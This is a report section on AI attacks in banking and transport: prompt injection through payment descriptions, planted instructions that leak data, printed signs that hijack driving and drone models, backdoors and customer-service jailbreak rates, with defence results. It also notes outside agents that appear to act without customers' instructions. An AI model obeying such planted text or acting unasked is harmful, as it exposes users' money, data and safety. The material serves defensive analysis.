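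| Customer's own agent | Anything the agent reads, or the company that runs it | Everything the customer's password opens | The agent sends her savings to a thief, and the bank refuses a refund |

Ordinary customers can already use AI agents that trade for them. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, which lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account. It has no built-in limit on losses, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), so customers must set their own limits on a subaccount to protect themselves. Trust Wallet, which belongs to Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, offers a similar kit. Agents using it follow rules set by the user, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). In both cases, the OECD describes possible harm and reports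 no actual harm.

### A false security message in a banking app

Anyone who sends money to a bank customer can usually add a short description, and the customer's AI assistant may later read it. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* what their security firm, Blue41, found when it tested the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

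1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02, with text for the assistant in the payment description.
2. The customer opens the app and asks to see her recent transactions.
3. The model reads the attacker's text along with her records and shows a false security message asking her to confirm her identity, as if the request came from the bank.

This is an indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no access to the customer's phone. The false message can mention her real transactions. Banks often tell customers who receive a suspicious email to ignore it and open the app instead, but here the app itself displays the message.

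bunq already had filters. In Blue41's tests, a filter easily caught a crude attempt, but a more careful text looked much like an ordinary payment description. It became harmful only when the software combined it with the customer's question and her account data. A filter that examines each description separately has little evidence to work with. The assistant's answer contains more, because a request to log in again has no place in a list of transactions.

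Vissers and Van hamme discussed several changes with bunq: showing the model fewer payment descriptions, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the answers, and monitoring the assistant for unusual output. They report that bunq's changes fixed the flaw, but their list of options doesn't show which ones bunq chose.

Leaving out descriptions is probably the most dependable of these options, since the model can't follow instructions in text it never receives. The assistant could still tell a customer her balance, but not what a payment was for. Restricting links would stop the assistant from sending customers to a fake website, though the assistant could still give them false information.

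The evidence comes from the firm that found the flaw, which has a commercial interest in such findings. The firm describes a controlled demonstration and gives no success rate, so this is good evidence that the attack was possible but not that it would usually work. A real attacker would also need a bank account to send the money from. A bank account is easier to trace than an anonymous email, although criminals often use accounts in other people's names.

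### Personal data in simulated banking tasks

The bunq demonstration relied on tricking a customer into revealing information, but an agent with the right tools could send the information out itself. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, tested this with a fictional banking agent in AgentDojo, the test bed of everyday agent tasks.

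The agent had 11 tools and 16 tasks, such as paying a bill or updating an address. The researchers planted text in material the agent read, telling it to email the customer's personal data to an attacker. They tried four versions that requested different combinations of data, with and without a password. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked any of the sensitive data.

Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models, but 40% of the time against Llama 4. The models protected passwords much better than other data. Every model except Llama 4 refused all planted requests for a password alone, but planted requests for only less sensitive data, such as a balance and an address, succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model's refusal to reveal a password is therefore poor evidence that it will protect a customer's other data.

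The attacks also disrupted the customers' own tasks. For most models, the share of these tasks completed fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when the planted text was present, so an attacker who steals nothing may still stop a bill from being paid.

The researchers then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Agents were most likely to leak data when they looked up account information, managed profiles and logins, or handled security alerts. These tasks involve fetching personal details or changing who has access, so the attacker's request resembles the customer's. Agents leaked less when they made payments or analysed spending. The experiment measured data theft, not theft of money, so it doesn't show that payments are safe to automate.

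The table shows what four defences did for GPT-4o. "Tasks completed" means ordinary tasks with no attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed (16 tasks) | Attack success rate (16 tasks) | Tasks completed (48 tasks) | Attack success rate (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Marking off text returned by tools | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeating the customer's request after each tool call | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
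| Detector that stops the agent | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Limiting the agent to the tools it needs | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

The detector blocked nearly all the attacks, but with it in place the agent failed at more than half of its ordinary work. Few customers would keep using such an assistant. Marking off the text barely improved security and made the agent slightly less useful.

Limiting the agent's tools worked best on the larger set of tasks. If a customer asks for her balance, the agent isn't given the email tool, so planted text can't make it email anyone. Alizadeh and colleagues write that all the defences made the agent less useful on these tasks, but their figures show that it completed slightly more of them with limited tools than with no defence. On the smaller set, however, it completed 8 of 16 tasks, down from 14. Several of those tasks depend on a bill or a letter,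 and an agent may not know which tools it needs until it has read the document.

The results for repeating the customer's request show that small tests can mislead. This defence looked perfectly secure but nearly useless on 16 tasks, and useful but not very secure on 48. A bank that ran only the first set would have misjudged both how secure and how useful the defence was.

All six models are now old, and the researchers mostly used one standard wording, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a bank would see today. The pattern across tasks is more likely to last because it depends on the agent's task as well as the model.

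### Customers who hand over their passwords

A bank can limit which tools its own assistant can use but has much less control over one that a customer brings. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 22 October that major US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Usually, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Most banks' terms forbid this because they require a human to log in.

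CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* followed a day later. Mills told CBS that many cases were simply customers sharing their login details with an agent the bank had not vetted. The CBS article builds on the Axios report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

People familiar with the matter told Mills that agents had contacted call centres, or appeared to act without instructions from the customer. One bank executive said it was hard to tell one agent from another, or to know whether the customer had authorised it. Customers may therefore have requested some of the actions that appeared independent.

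Morgan Stanley has begun to block outside agents, according to Mills's sources, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts can be true, because an agent that logs in with its owner's permission breaks the bank's rules without being rogue, and a bank may also block agents as a precaution. But if banks struggle to recognise agents, Morgan Stanley's failure to observe rogue ones is weak evidence that there were none.

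Most of the banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already work this way. The agent connects through its own channel, where it can see balances and transactions but can't move money. The bank can then tell which activity comes from software and cut off the agent without locking out the customer.

Read-only access protects customers' money better than their data. An agent that can read a customer's transactions can still be tricked into emailing them to a stranger if it has an email tool, and the bank doesn't control which other tools the agent has. Read-only access also won't satisfy customers who want an agent to pay their bills. Several executives told Mills that they recognised this and wanted a middle ground, but thought it too risky to be permissive for now. A customer who can't get permission for her agent to make payments may give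 it her password again.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation, in which an internal AI tool plays a part.

The attackers had spent months getting into employees' computers. In September they persuaded an engineer to download malware disguised as a coding test for a job. On 20 October they used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals.

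Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", or having a model write software from ordinary descriptions. In June an engineer looking for a popular AI coding tool had clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered program. But the attackers used the AI tool only as bait, and another kind of popular tool might have worked as well. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but by then the attackers had learned whom he worked with.

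Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the internal tool the only new element. The other steps relied on a fake recruiter, malware, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and he says "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so he has his own interest in how people understand the theft.

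His argument doesn't establish whether the thieves used AI themselves. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Attackers can use a model at many stages of an attack even if none of those stages requires one, and the victim may not be able to tell from its logs who or what wrote the recruiter's messages.

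The attackers might well have reached the two developers' systems without the internal AI tool, since they already controlled a colleague's computer and had shown a lot of patience. Still, an internal tool that can help someone move from one employee's computer to another's needs strict limits. Training it to obey staff and ignore outsiders would have given little protection, because the attackers were working from a staff computer.

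Binance rebuilt the tool and the affected wallet system, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). It has since hired Mandiant and two other firms to review its security, according to Bulusu's *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (2026). Their findings could help settle the dispute if Binance publishes them.

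### Controls that banks already have

Many of the controls that banks developed against forged cheques and stolen cards can also contain a hijacked agent.

A transaction limit caps the loss from a single mistake. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to €100 per payment and €300 per day, and checks her account once a week. If someone hijacks the agent just after she checks, she can lose at most €2,100 before she checks again. Without the daily limit, the agent could repeat €100 payments until the account was empty. A trading agent needs a different kind of limit, because it can lose money through bad trades without paying anyone. Keeping only a small sum in the agent's subaccount would cap those losses, as long as the agent can't borrow or add more money.

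Dual approval requires two people to agree to a payment. Maria's building firm might let an agent prepare a payment to a supplier but require both Maria and the finance manager to approve anything above €5,000. The agent can't give either approval. The control weakens if both people read only the agent's summary of the invoice, because one planted instruction could then mislead them both. At least one of them should compare the account number with the firm's own records.

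EU rules add a similar check for consumers. For most online payments, a customer has to prove her identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a phone. Her approval is valid only for a particular amount and payee, so an agent can't change either afterwards. She still has to read what she is approving, and exemptions let some small payments through without the second proof.

In fraud scoring, a program automatically compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and with known frauds, using details such as the amount, the payee and the device. If the score is high, the bank delays or refuses the payment, or questions the customer.

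Even a good fraud-scoring system raises mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and the system catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the honest ones. The bank then has about 5,090 payments to examine, of which fewer than 2% are fraudulent. Customers' AI agents could make it harder to tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. A legitimate agent may log in at odd hours from a data centre, like a thief's program, and a hijacked agent may look the same to the bank as it did before.

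Fraud scoring would probably not flag the €0.02 transfer in the bunq demonstration, because thieves rarely send money to their victims. It would be more likely to flag the later transfer, in which the thief used the customer's login details to send her savings to a new payee.

The last step is reversing the payment, and the chance of success depends heavily on the type of payment. Card customers can dispute a charge through their bank. A bank transfer is harder to recover because the receiving bank has to find the money before the thief moves it on, and instant transfers arrive within seconds. Nobody can simply cancel a confirmed cryptocurrency transaction, although exchanges and the companies that issue some tokens can freeze stolen funds.

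Constantin reports that the thieves in the Binance case emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes. By 3 November, partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or roughly 45%. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance had put the frozen amount at about $3 billion and promised to cover all losses. Customers of a smaller exchange might not get their money back, and personal data cannot be recovered once an agent has emailed it to a stranger.

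### Who bears the loss

If someone hijacks an agent and steals from its owner, the owner's right to a refund can depend on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Banks in the EU and the UK normally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. They can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent with her security details, and a bank might argue that giving a password to an unvetted agent is gross negligence.

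In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. The limit doesn't apply if the consumer gave the person who made the transfer access to her account, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators wrote this exception with people and organisations in mind, so it is unclear how it applies to a software agent. A customer who shared her password may have no right to a refund.

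Since October 2024, British rules have also required banks to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into paying by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraud. But the rules don't clearly cover payments made by a hijacked agent, because the fraudster manipulates the software and may never communicate with its owner.

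In Singapore, a bank must cover a customer's losses from certain phishing scams if it failed to take required precautions. Under the Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks must alert customers to outgoing payments, watch for accounts being drained, and block high-risk activity for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token. The framework excludes payments that customers authorise themselves, so paying a bill through an AI agent could again raise the question of who authorised the payment.

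### What supervisors require

Financial supervisors mostly regulate AI through general rules on technology and risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and many cryptocurrency firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. The most important institutions must also let skilled testers attack their live systems at least once every three years. DORA doesn't mention prompt injection, but a tester could reasonably try to mislead a bank's assistant through a payment description.

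The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. An assistant that only explains transactions would not normally count as high-risk, even though an attacker could use it to deceive customers.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including a duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers and a regime that makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. The regulator thus avoids writing rules for technology that soon changes, but each bank has to decide how much testing is enough.

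In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk that cover generative AI and agents. Under the guidelines, the authority would expect a financial institution to keep an inventory of its AI systems and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The inventory would not include customers' own agents.

Banks also have to report serious incidents much faster than OpenAI reported the Medicare breach. Under DORA, a financial firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks have 36 hours after determining that a sufficiently serious computer security incident has occurred. These deadlines apply to the bank, not to the developer of an agent that breaks in. They also start only when the bank knows something is wrong, and it may take a long time to find out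 if the agent logged in with a customer's password.

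## What are the main threats in transport?

Only some of the AI in transport has to act within seconds. A car approaching a pedestrian has a second or two to brake, whereas a bank can hold a suspicious payment for hours while it checks. An airline's booking assistant faces much the same threats as a bank's assistant, but someone can attack a model that steers a car just by putting up a sign.

| Use | Where an attack or accident can enter | What is at stake | Worst plausible consequence |
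|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and service agents | Passengers' messages, partners' web pages and notes in bookings | Fares, refunds and passenger records | Thieves get the travel plans and passport details of many passengers |
| Assistants inside vehicles | Speech, messages and web pages, or the carmaker's cloud service | Location history, locks and cabin controls | Someone unlocks many cars at once, or startles a driver at speed |
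| Models that drive or plan from camera images | Any writing in the camera's view | Control of the vehicle | The vehicle hits someone |
| Logistics and control-room tools | Shipping documents, parcel labels, emails and maintenance reports | Cargo, schedules and what staff believe is happening | Staff act on a false summary and cause a collision |

### Service agents and cabin assistants

The best-known customer service case involved no attacker. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because a chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The chatbot may not have been a generative system, since the conversation took place in November 2022 and Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked. Even so, airlines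 should expect to be held to what their assistants promise honest passengers.

Dishonest customers can manipulate a company's chatbot. In December 2023, a visitor got a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for a dollar, but he never got the car. Passenger records are a more serious target, although the intruders who used Claude to get into an airline's systems did not need to fool an assistant run by the airline. Attacks on a simulated airline support agent have often succeeded in tests, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence that real agents are secure.

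AI assistants in cars can operate parts of the car as well as talk. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto describes two in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). One runs in the cloud and handles tasks from conversation to vehicle control, and the other runs in the car and can operate its hardware. A planted instruction that opened a window on the motorway would be a nuisance, but one that unlocked a door in a car park could let someone steal the car.

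A cloud service also gives an intruder a way to reach many cars at once. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* reports that researchers in Gothenburg examined 413 security flaws in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024. They found that flaws had shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. The study was not about AI, but cloud assistants add to these connected services, where flaws are now appearing.

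A carmaker can limit the damage by passing the assistant's commands through ordinary software that accepts only commands on a fixed list and refuses some of those while the car is moving. The assistant then cannot control the brakes or steering. This protection is weaker if the driver can give spoken instructions directly to the model that drives the car.

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested how garbled text instructions affect NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models. These are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce a planned path with written reasoning. The researchers changed only the spelling, capitals or word order of the text, as a faulty speech recogniser might. In simulated drives based on 50 recorded clips, the garbled text pushed the car off its proper path in up to 72% of runs.

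The researchers counted a run if the garbled text added more than a set amount of error for a sustained period. Their figure is therefore not a crash rate, although collisions and driving in the wrong lane also became more common. The attacker could not add instructions, so the test measured how fragile the models were more than whether they would follow an attacker's instructions. Simple rules for filtering the text helped substantially.

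The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to how it drove. Sometimes the path changed a lot while the reasoning barely changed, and sometimes the reverse. An investigator who relied on the model's explanation after a crash could therefore miss the cause.

### How a sign can become an instruction

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, uses a vision encoder to turn a camera image into lists of numbers of the kind it uses for words. The language model then processes the image together with its written instructions. A word in the image can therefore influence the output in much the same way as a typed one, and nothing reliably marks it as part of the scene rather than as an instruction.

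Text in a scene can mislead the model about what an object is. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models whose accuracy fell by an average of 26% when misleading text appeared in the picture. Text can also act as an instruction, a form of indirect prompt injection through the physical world.

A car has to obey a diversion sign that road workers put up that morning, whereas Maria's email assistant never has a good reason to obey an advertisement. So the car's developer can't train it to ignore all instructions from strangers. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out that checking who issued an instruction might work in a household, where the device knows everyone, but not on a public street. They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

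### Experiments with cars, drones and robots

Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs against two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B. The models had to choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, help a drone find a police car, and decide what a car should do next. The researchers searched for signs that worked on one set of images, then tried them on images they had held back.

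The researchers also drove a small robot car up to another vehicle that blocked its way. They placed a printed sign on or beside that vehicle, and scored the command the model gave in response to photographs from the car's camera. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task and setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
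|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, simulated images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, street photographs with a sign added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

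InternVL looks more resistant, but it was also worse at the tasks. It gave the attacker's answer in a third of the street scenes even without the sign, so adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. In one of the robot car tests, GPT-4o identified a risk of collision if the car moved forward, but then treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe.

In a simulated flight over a city, a drone with two roofs to land on always landed on the clear one. When the other roof, which was covered in debris, had a sign on it, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

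Unlike a stranger at the roadside, these attackers knew the system's written instructions and could test signs on the model as often as they liked. These advantages mattered because signs with obvious wording often failed.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker with less knowledge, who put text on everyday objects without knowing what the user would ask. In two simulators, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in most combinations of model and task. But the researchers counted any answer containing the attacker's chosen word as a success, so a model that mentioned the text and refused to follow it could still count as fooled.

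Their test on a small wheeled vehicle is more convincing because the model had to choose from a short list of movements. Attacks on six models succeeded 80% to 98% of the time in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor route. Success fell to 5% to 36% when the object was five metres away, and to 3% to 31% when the camera saw it at a steep angle. Carmakers have little reason to be reassured by these lower rates, because road signs are large enough to read from much further away.

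In simulation, attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 16% to 35% of the time, less often than attacks on the other models. Ling and colleagues suggest that this was because Haiku was worse at reading text in images. Attacks that used faint text in medical scans may have failed against some models for the same reason.

An attacker may also want to delay a vehicle. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. Attackers can also tamper with training data to plant a backdoor. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies a backdoor that uses graffiti as part of its trigger.

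None of these experiments tested a full-size car on a public road. The models tested with physical signs were also general-purpose and are now old. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that self-driving cars "may be vulnerable", the wording used in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), which announced Burbano and colleagues' work.

### Do cars on the road use such models?

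Li Auto began mass production of cars with its own vision-language-action model in the first half of 2026. The model combines perception, prediction and planning, and uses cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An update started going out to nearly a million users on 10 September, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that XPENG, another Chinese carmaker, began a full rollout of its own system twelve days later. Li Auto describes its system as assisted driving, so the driver still has to watch the road.

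Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes the AI in its driverless taxis as having a fast component that combines cameras, lidar and radar, and a slower vision-language model for complex scenes. Waymo (2026) says that the fast component handles real-time control. A misleading sign would therefore probably have most of its effect on the slower model's decisions, such as whether a road is closed.

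Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, saying that even the best models "still hallucinate". He considers it risky to rely on a single end-to-end model that turns camera images into driving commands. Yet Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that a model trained end to end controls Waymo's own fleet. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can train its components together and still check their output separately. Security depends on whether that check can overrule the model.

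There seem to be few public reports of anyone hijacking a vehicle through its AI model. Investigators could miss an attack that used a sign to mislead the model, because the attacker can remove the sign before anyone looks for it. Carmakers could make these attacks easier to discover by keeping the camera images from the seconds before a crash or an unexplained manoeuvre, though the images would also show passers-by.

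### Warehouses and control rooms

Warehouse robots read many labels, most of them written by people outside the company. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested a similar task, in which a model plans how a robot arm should sort toy fruit and vegetables into baskets. They put 20 different notes on the table, one at a time, and gave three models photographs of the scene, but the arm didn't move.

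The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note, which never misled any model. Each model was tested on only 180 different combinations of attack, layout and command, each repeated ten times with settings that kept the model's answers nearly constant, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of trials. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
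|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second check worked much better here than a similar defence did on cancer images. The checker had the operator's command and only had to decide whether the plan followed it, which is easier than recognising malicious content in an unfamiliar picture.

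Covering the text is the most reliable defence, but it also stops the robot from reading labels. A warehouse could avoid this problem by identifying parcels with a barcode scanner and hiding the writing from the planning model, but a car can't do the same with road signs. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes made to look like official orders were the most successful against GPT-4o and Gemini. This is a concern for driving because official-looking signs are the ones a car most needs to follow.

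*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) found that when robots work together, an injected instruction could spread from one robot's agent to others through shared parts of their prompts. A logistics company could reduce this risk by passing only fixed fields between robots, such as a parcel number and a shelf, instead of free text.

In a control room, an assistant might summarise alarms, maintenance reports and messages from drivers. A person must act on its output before it reaches equipment, but that person may be busy and may not have read the originals. On railways, a separate system called interlocking controls signals and points. It strongly protects against the worst outcome by blocking conflicting routes, whatever the dispatcher requests, but it does not protect against a summary that omits a cracked rail.

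In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies, with partners in several other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions, and recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. An assistant set up this way can still misinform staff, but an attacker who plants text in what it reads can't make it move a crane or change a signal.

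### Systems that can overrule the model

Asking a person to confirm each action does not work while a vehicle is moving. If a driver took five seconds to read and answer a question, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 70 metres, but it could brake to a stop within about 14 metres on a dry road. A driver can still intervene, but only by noticing the danger without being asked. Confirmation is useful again once the vehicle has stopped, for instance when a driverless taxi halts at a confusing road closure and asks remote staff for advice.

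During those seconds, other software has to do the checking. NVIDIA describes a driving system in which one set of software includes Alpamayo and a separate, safety-certified set does its own perception and planning. If a sign misleads the model into treating a blocked road as clear, lidar and radar still detect the obstacle because their measurements don't depend on the sign's text. Emergency braking that relies on those measurements can then stop the car.

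As with layers of filters, the benefit depends on the model and the braking system failing independently. If a sign fools the model nine times out of ten and the braking system independently misses one obstacle in a thousand, a collision should follow in about nine cases out of 10,000. A second camera feeding the same model would add hardly any protection, since it would capture the same sign.

An obstacle detector also can't catch every bad decision. Lidar may not detect an obstacle in time when a vehicle turns into a closed street or an aircraft lands on the wrong roof. Detecting these mistakes requires other information that the model can't overrule, such as a map, the state of a traffic light or a list of approved landing sites.

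If the checks disagree, the vehicle usually makes a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop on its own. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the automated system has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over or the car stops.

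Attackers can also exploit safe stops. A safety system that treats stopping as harmless will not overrule a model that a sign has tricked into stopping, so a few signs could block a street full of driverless taxis. Stopping in a motorway lane or a tunnel is dangerous, and a drone can't stop without landing somewhere. In Burbano and colleagues' simulated flight, the model was already choosing where to make an emergency landing, so the attack took over the safety procedure itself.

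### Vehicle and aviation rules

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to watch for attacks on cars already sold. In the EU it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't use it, and China has its own mandatory standard, which has covered new types of vehicle since January 2026. The UN regulation was written before carmakers used language models to drive cars, but its duties are broad enough to cover them.

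Many carmakers follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard, to show that they meet the regulation. Its method for analysing threats would apply to a misleading sign roughly as follows.

1. Engineers identify what needs protecting, here the car's driving decisions, and the harm if it fails, such as hitting a pedestrian.
2. They describe how an attacker could cause that harm.
3. They rate the severity of the harm, which is as high as it can be.
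4. They rate how feasible the attack is, considering the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it takes.
5. They combine the ratings and decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it.

The fourth step is the most open to disagreement. The attack looks easy because a printed sign needs no special equipment, but harder given that the attackers in Burbano and colleagues' study needed the system's written instructions and many attempts on the model. Tests on the production model would give engineers a better basis for the rating than either argument.

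Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. The EU's Part-IS rules, which took full effect in February 2026, require airlines, airports and other aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance is mainly for models trained to do one job, where developers can specify in advance the conditions the model must handle. It is poorly suited to general-purpose language models because developers cannot list every input such a model might receive.

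An airline's booking assistant falls largely outside these safety rules because a wrong refund doesn't endanger a flight. Passengers who lose money or personal data through the assistant rely on the same consumer and data protection laws as customers of any other business.

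## Does the domain change how often attacks succeed, or what they cost?

In a test of ten simulated customer service agents, the airline agent was by far the easiest to manipulate. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured how often a customer could talk an agent into something it shouldn't do, such as waiving a fee or revealing someone's records.

### Ten simulated service desks

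Zhang used 100 direct prompt injections, about ten for each agent. Each of five models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2) played every agent and replied once to each message. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how fully it complied. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives approximate success rates for the eight agents whose results Zhang discusses.

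| Simulated agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline support | 56% |
| Hotel front desk | 28% |
| Bank, car dealer and shopping hotline | 13% to 17% |
| Property site, health portal and second-hand marketplace | 2% to 6% |

The airline's rate is so far above the others that chance is unlikely to explain it. The order of the other rates is much less certain, because each rate comes from about 50 replies. One reply changes a rate by about two percentage points, and a single message that succeeded against all five models would add about ten. Zhang warns against treating the results as a ranking of real-world risk.

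Zhang also found that attack success rates varied by model, from an estimated 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, after adjusting for the mix of agents and differences between the judges. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the gaps between agents are more useful today than the rates.

Zhang stopped each conversation after one reply, but a real customer who is refused can keep arguing. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over several, and the models ranked differently in the two kinds of test. Longer conversations might change the ranking of the service desks too.

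The agents also had no tools, so they couldn't pay a refund or open a record. A reply scored 4 if the agent agreed to a request but admitted it lacked the access to carry it out. That score seems fair for the airline, because a promise can cost a company money, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misinformed an honest passenger. It makes less sense for the health portal, because an agent that can't open somebody's records discloses nothing by promising to send them.

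Using models as judges also adds uncertainty. The two judges gave similar scores overall, but they could share the same mistakes, and Zhang recommends having people check a sample. The judges were told to rate how fully the agent complied, whether or not the request broke a rule. The airline agent was told to follow all airline policies but wasn't given any, so some of its 56% may be concessions that a real airline would have allowed.

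### Is it the sector or the request?

The details of the test suggest that something other than health care itself explains the health portal's low rate, so the result may not mean that a hospital's agents are harder to fool.

One possible explanation is how much freedom the agents had. The airline, hotel and bank agents could consider goodwill gestures, such as a waived fee, "within caps". The health portal's instructions didn't mention such gestures and required the agent to follow privacy laws such as HIPAA. An agent that can offer goodwill gestures has to judge how generous to be, and a customer can influence that judgement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on the bank's agent succeeded about as often as attacks on the shopping hotline, whose instructions didn't mention goodwill.

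The attackers also wanted different things. Most of the messages to the health portal sought patients' records or other confidential information, while those to the airline included requests for refunds and waived charges. Developers train models to protect personal data, so models can easily refuse to send out a medical file. A request to waive a charge is harder to refuse because customer service staff waive charges every day.

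A fairer experiment would swap the requests, asking the airline's agent for another passenger's passport details and a hospital's billing agent to cancel a charge. If the airline's agent still did far worse, the sector would be a plausible cause. If attack success depended on the type of request instead, the hospital's agent might be as easy to manipulate as the airline's. The second result seems more likely, because Alizadeh and colleagues found large differences between tasks within a single simulated bank.

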